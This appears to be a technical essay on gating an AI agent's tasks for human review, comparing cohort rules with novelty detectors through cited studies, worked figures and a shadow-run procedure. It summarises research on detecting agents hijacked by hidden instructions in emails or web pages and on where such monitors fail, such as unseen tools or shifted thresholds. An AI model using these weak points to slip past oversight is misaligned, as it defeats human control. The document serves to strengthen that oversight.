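The advice to start with simple rules is older than language-model agents. The first rule in Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, is "Don't be afraid to launch a product without machine learning." He argues that a model needs data, that a model adapted from another problem will probably do worse than basic heuristics, and that a heuristic gets about half of the gain people expect from machine learning. One of his examples is a filter that blocks publishers who have sent spam before, which is a cohort rule with the publisher as the cohort. Yan's *The First Rule of Machine Learning* repeated the advice in 2021 and stressed the need for good labels.

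Guides for agents now give similar advice. AWS starts every new agent in the lowest tier, regardless of how well it did in tests. tianpan.co recommends that every agent start by only suggesting actions, because real requests almost never match the ones in an evaluation.

These guides give advice from experience, and none reports an experiment comparing the two approaches. Zinkevich also writes mostly about rankings and filters, where users' clicks soon reveal a bad result and most mistakes do little harm.

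His third rule limits the first. It advises a team with data and a clear aim to move from a complex heuristic to machine learning, because a complex heuristic is hard to maintain. He means a model that learns from labelled outcomes, which a novelty detector does not use. To follow this advice fully, the support company would train a model on checked runs to predict failure. For a training set of 1,000 labelled examples, he recommends about a dozen features chosen by people.

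### How much data a detector needs

If the first premise is about the number of tasks, it is wrong for novelty detectors. The split-conformal method needs only 99 set-aside tasks, without outcome labels, for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The support company receives that many tasks in a morning. A cohort rule needs 299 checked runs for each cohort.

A new deployment lacks examples of what the detector should catch. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including new classes, blurred pictures and images designed to fool the network. Thresholds worked best when the team chose them using examples of the threat the monitor would face. Examples of other threats were not an adequate substitute, and by one measure adding them produced worse thresholds than using familiar images alone.

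Detectors that learn from labels need much more data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* warns that reliable boundaries take substantial labelled data from both inside and outside the system's domain. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested a detector that classifies agent sessions as ordinary or attacked. Its AUROC rose from 0.58 with roughly 35 labelled sessions to 0.80 with 350 and 0.94 with 3,500. On a second collection with subtler attacks, its AUROC reached only 0.73 with all the labels.

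In the first week, before any outcomes have been checked, a cohort rule would escalate every task, while a novelty detector would pass most tasks of any common kind, including those the agent gets wrong. The premise is sound if "data" means checked outcomes.

### How much novelty the attributes reveal

A new tool is the clearest case for the second premise. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors to recognise agents that hidden instructions in an email or web page had diverted from their task. They then disguised a growing share of the tool names, so that the detectors met tools they had never seen:

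| Detector | Harmless sessions flagged, all tools known | Harmless sessions flagged, all tools unknown | AUROC, known to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls | 4.5% | 73.7% | 0.936 to 0.674 |
| Simpler model that counts tool calls | 19.2% | 65.7% | 0.879 to 0.787 |
| Simpler model that ignores tool names | 28.4% | 28.4% | 0.830 throughout |

Once about half of the calls used unknown tools, the first two detectors no longer outperformed the third. Training the network with some tool names hidden kept its false-positive rate between 5 and 7 per cent, though its AUROC still fell to 0.794. A cohort rule can recognise this kind of novelty with only a list of tools. If the rule escalates every session that uses an unlisted tool, the detector doesn't have to score the sessions on which it performs worst.

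Attributes are much less useful when the tools are familiar but their content is unusual. Zavrak gave one detector only the tool name, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the response. Its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.92 for the same kind of network given the text of the arguments and responses. The attacks mostly changed that text rather than the choice of tools.

The detector without the text did reach 0.90 when the training and test sessions came from the same tasks, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. Recorded attributes can therefore identify the kind of task under way, which a cohort rule needs, even when they reveal little about whether the task is going wrong.

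The support company can test this premise on its own log. For each of the last 100 failures, a reviewer would check whether any recorded attribute distinguishes it from successes in the same cohort. If 70 have such an attribute, for example a particular tool, language or payment method, finer rules are promising. If only 10 do, the company needs a gate that reads the content.

### Reading and correcting a rule

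A supervisor at the support desk can read the rule "escalate delivery changes until 299 checked runs are clean", object that it is too strict for one-day delays, and edit it that afternoon. A novelty score of 14.2 is much harder for the supervisor to dispute, although looking at the nearest past tasks may help.

A readable rule can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses explicit rules to vet agents' tools, warns that a deterministic policy can contain a wrong rule or lack an exception. It recommends checking which rules the tests cover, deliberately altering rules to see whether the tests fail, and having other people write some of the scenarios.

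Corrections may also fail to carry over to new cases. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes 170 rules for judging agents' commands, which gave the right verdict in 96.7 per cent of 630 realistic scenarios. Yang had already patched the rules by then and doesn't present the result as a test on unseen cases. A follow-up, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), tested a hand-written set of rules for cloud systems on cases held back from development. Accuracy rose only from 48 to 56 per cent, because a pattern that matches a harmful command also matches its harmless counterpart.

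Those rules judge individual commands by their wording. A cohort rule only has to decide whether a task belongs to a group with a good record, which is easier, so the result is a warning about adding more and more patterns to it. Reviewers can easily go through 12 cohorts in a meeting, but not 480.

### Producing the evidence

The fourth premise is the strongest. Reviewing escalated tasks produces a record of what the agent got right and wrong, and nobody can tell whether a detector's flags are useful without that record. However, once a cohort qualifies, only random audits add to its record.

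Zinkevich describes a similar problem with spam filtering, where the filter hides the messages that would show whether it is wrong. He suggests letting a random 1 per cent of traffic bypass the filter. That would be reckless for an agent that moves money, but having the agent draft work on escalated tasks under supervision can provide similar evidence.

A company that starts with cohort rules can still compute and store a novelty score for every task from the first day, without acting on it. Zinkevich recommends saving a model's inputs when the system uses them, because the underlying data can change later. For example, a customer's order history will look different in a month.

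### Where rules do badly

Cohort rules need a category, and some tasks don't have a reliable one. An office assistant might be asked to "sort out Thursday", which could involve a calendar, several emails and a room booking. A model could assign a category, but its mistakes could then lead to wrong decisions at the gate. A detector can score the text of the request without a category.

Having many tiny cohorts also adds review work. Suppose 20 large cohorts receive 800 of the company's 1,000 daily tasks, and 180 small ones share the other 200. Each small cohort gets about 1.1 tasks a day and needs around nine months to reach 299. Until then, reviewers have 200 extra tasks a day, or nearly 17 hours of work. A detector could let tasks that closely resemble proven ones skip this review, but the resemblance may be misleading.

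Cohort rules also can't look for a combination of events, such as an address change followed by a replacement order, unless somebody has thought of it. Studies of computer logs offer only a rough parallel, because the simpler methods they tested were statistical rather than hand-written rules. Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data*, found that the most common kind of anomaly was also the easiest to detect. Deep learning had its greatest advantage on contextual anomalies, which are entries that are ordinary by themselves but unusual where they occur. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) likewise found that only its two deep-learning methods caught these reliably.

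Rules also do badly when an agent misbehaves within a familiar kind of task. *StepShield* (2026) compared a set of fixed patterns with a language model that judged the same agent runs. The patterns caught 86 per cent of the runs in which the agent misbehaved, but also flagged 78 per cent of the other runs. The language model caught 95 per cent and flagged 5.6 per cent. About 8 per cent of the test runs involved misbehaviour, so 9 per cent of the patterns' flags were correct, compared with 60 per cent of the model's.

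These results are good evidence for adding a gate that interprets content, but they don't show that a novelty detector would work as well. The model in StepShield assesses whether behaviour is acceptable, and Zavrak's detector was trained on labelled attacks.

Finally, rules delay harmless new work and take up reviewers' time. If five Hungarian refunds arrive each day, the agent needs two months to qualify for them, and reviewers spend 25 hours on the checks. If the agent reads Hungarian well, the company gains only evidence from the checks, while its Hungarian customers wait longer than everyone else. For small refunds, the company might accept an upper limit of 3 per cent instead of 1, which takes 100 clean runs and 20 days.

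Learning the rules from past runs doesn't remove this problem. *AgentGuardian* (2026) derives access rules from an agent's harmless runs, and it caught 18 of 20 policy violations. Half of the harmless runs it rejected had unusually long inputs or processing times. The rest followed legitimate workflows that were missing from the runs it learned from.

### Rules and learned models on the same traffic

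As of October 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of cohort rules and novelty detectors on the same agent traffic. The closest is *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that blocks hijacked agents in three layers. The first uses either rules or XGBoost, a trained collection of decision trees, and an allowlist and a language model follow. Two other comparisons come from Abbasi and colleagues and from StepShield:

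| Test | Simple rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer system on its own benchmark | 89.3% of legitimate work completed, 95.3% of attacks blocked | 96.4% completed, 96.8% blocked |
| The same system on two outside benchmarks | 87.1% completed, 93.2% blocked | 69.1% completed, 91.2% blocked |
| Hijacked agents in the AgentDojo benchmark | AUROC 0.998 with five fixed attack phrases | AUROC 0.996 with a trained text classifier |
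| Agent runs that broke a rule | 86% caught, 78% of other runs flagged | 95% caught, 5.6% of other runs flagged |

In Agent-Sentry, the trained model did better on the home benchmark, but the rules held up much better elsewhere. This comparison uses the partial-coverage setting, the only one with results for both versions. With full coverage, the rules let 95 to 99.8 per cent of legitimate work through, which suggests that extending them helps a great deal.

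The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence for rules than it looks, because the attackers in that benchmark used a few fixed phrases and a real attacker could change the wording. When a simple method does this well, it may only be because the test was easy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found a similar problem in network security. On one recording of an attack, a boxplot, which flags values far outside the usual range, matched a deep-learning detector overall and beat it at low false-positive rates.

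Results also transfer badly between benchmarks. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark was at chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request reached 0.93 without training on either benchmark. An operator therefore has to run its own comparison rather than choose a gate from published scores.

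### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the detector scores live tasks and the company records its flags without acting on them. The rules carry on as before, so every task falls into one of four groups:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules escalate it | A person sees it already | A person sees it already |
| Rules pass it | The detector's possible contribution | Compare with a random sample |

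1. Fix the rules, the detector and its threshold. Choose a threshold that produces no more flags than reviewers could handle in normal service.
2. Run both on tasks that arrived after the detector's reference set was complete.
3. Count the tasks that only the detector flags. If there are hardly any, it can't add much, and the trial can stop here. Zinkevich recommends the same first check for any new model, which is to measure how much its results differ from the current system's.
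4. Have reviewers check those tasks and a random sample that neither gate flagged, mixed together so that they don't know which is which.
5. Compare the failures found per review.

Suppose the rules pass 800 of the company's 1,000 daily tasks and the detector flags 40 of those. After 15 days, reviewers have checked 600 tasks that only the detector flagged and found 12 failures, or 2 per cent. In the random sample, 0.5 per cent failed. Reviewers therefore find four times as many failures per task when they check the detector's flags as when they check random unflagged tasks.

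Twelve failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent range for 12 in 600 is about 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, and the random sample adds more uncertainty. With three failures in 600 random tasks, the true ratio of the two failure rates could be between 1.1 and 22. With 12 failures in 2,400 random tasks, the range narrows to between 1.6 and 10. Reviewing the larger sample takes 200 hours, but the company can count tasks from its routine audits towards it if the agent and the rules haven't changed since those audits.

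Even with a fourfold improvement, the detector would catch only 17 per cent of the failures that get past the rules. At these rates, it would flag 0.8 failures a day and miss 3.8 among the 760 tasks that neither gate flags. Reviewers would check 50 flags for each failure they found, although the true number could be between about 30 and 100. Checking 50 flags takes just over four hours. The detector is worth using if preventing one failure is worth that much time, as it may be for a misdirected refund of $2,000 but probably not for one of $15.

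The run can also show whether the rules are too strict. If tasks almost never fail when the rules escalate them but the detector passes them, the company may be able to lower the minimum number of runs for some of those tasks' cohorts.

### Spending the reviews on finer cohorts

Beating a random sample is a weak test of a detector, since the company could instead use the 600 reviews to split up its passed cohorts. Suppose reviewers suggest six kinds of refund that might cause trouble, such as those for gift cards or for orders paid partly with loyalty points, and check 100 of each. If the agent fails on 8 per cent of the loyalty-point refunds and 0.5 per cent of the others, the reviewers would find about 10 or 11 failures, nearly as many as the detector would.

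Eight of those would be in one identifiable group, loyalty-point refunds. The company could escalate all such refunds from the next day, or fix the problem by correcting the agent's instructions. The 12 failures the detector found might have nothing in common, in which case the company would have to keep paying for its flags.

If all six suggestions are wrong, however, 600 reviews would find only about three failures. Finer cohorts are therefore better when reviewers have good reasons to suspect particular groups, and the detector is better when failures are scattered or nobody knows where to look. A company that isn't sure could give 300 reviews to each and continue with whichever finds more failures.

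### Combining the two gates

The cohort rules run first and escalate every task without a sufficient record. The detector then checks the remaining tasks, which belong to cohorts that have passed. For example, it compares a refund only with past refunds that reviewers marked as correct, so it never has to assess an unknown tool. Adding the detector this way can only add escalations, so it catches more failures but doesn't reduce the reviews that small cohorts need. AWS's design also combines a kind of novelty check with fixed rules. It compares each tool call with the agent's past tool use before the call runs, and separate permissions that deny by default act as a backstop.

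**A separate threshold for each cohort.** A single false-positive rate for all traffic can hide a cohort that the detector flags nearly every time. Suppose the company now handles 20 Hungarian refunds a day and all four of these cohorts have qualified:

| Cohort | Harmless tasks a day | Flagged with one shared threshold | Flagged with a 5% threshold per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| English refunds | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | 30 |
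| English address changes | 300 | 6 (2%) | 15 |
| English account questions | 80 | 16 (20%) | 4 |
| Hungarian refunds | 20 | 19 (95%) | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 |

Reviewers have 50 false alarms a day either way, but the shared threshold escalates almost every Hungarian refund.

Abbasi and colleagues found that thresholds do behave this unevenly. One of their detectors flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions in familiar domains. When they tested it on domains left out of training, it flagged 10.6 per cent of harmless web sessions, and its recall in banking fell from about 80 to 35 per cent. The same threshold was therefore too strict for web sessions and too lenient for banking.

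Each cohort with its own threshold needs its own set-aside tasks. A 5 per cent threshold requires at least 19, and with exactly 19 the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 18 per cent. Resetting a threshold doesn't make the detector better at recognising failures. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds with 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain, one detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72 per cent to 22–31 per cent, but another detector caught only 12 to 27 per cent of attacks after the reset.

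The flag rate can differ between request types. If flagged account questions fail far more often than flagged refunds, the company should allow more flags on account questions.

**Clustering flagged tasks to propose new cohorts.** The company can group flagged tasks by the similarity of their embeddings and ask a reviewer what each group has in common. Suppose 90 of the 600 tasks from the shadow run are refunds on orders paid partly with loyalty points, and 7 of the 12 failures are among them, a failure rate of 7.8 per cent. The payment method is a recorded attribute, so the company can make these refunds a cohort of their own. It should first check some new refunds of this kind, because a group picked for its many failures will usually look worse than it is.

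The remaining 510 flags contain five failures, or 1 per cent. That is too few failures to distinguish this rate from the 0.5 per cent in the random sample. The detector helped the company find a useful rule, but it may not be worth running as a permanent gate once that rule is in place.

*AgentGuard* (2026) automates a similar process for coding agents, starting from failures instead of novel tasks. It groups reviewed failures into recurring patterns, turns each pattern into a conditional rule and merges rules that overlap. It activates only the rules relevant to each new instruction. A new deployment doesn't have the collection of failures this method needs, but it can start clustering novelty flags in the first week.

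### Which gate suits which conditions

| Condition | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few large task types with reliable labels | Rules | Each cohort soon collects enough checked runs |
| New tools, applications or languages arrive often, and the log records them | Rules | A list recognises them, while trained detectors may raise many false alarms |
| Customers or auditors can demand an explanation | Rules | People can read, contest and correct the reason for a decision |
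| Free-text requests with no reliable category | Detector, with random audits | There is nothing dependable to group by |
| Harmless new work is common, and delay costs more than an occasional mistake | Detector | It can pass tasks that resemble proven ones without waiting for a full record |
| A long tail of tiny cohorts | Both | Rules handle the large cohorts, and novelty scores help reviewers decide which of the rest to check first |
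| Large passed cohorts with varied requests, and a shadow run that finds enough extra failures per review | Both | The detector can find unusual tasks that share a label with ordinary ones |
| Failures on tasks that look familiar, such as fraud or an unannounced policy change | Neither alone | The company needs random audits and a model that judges content or predicts failure |
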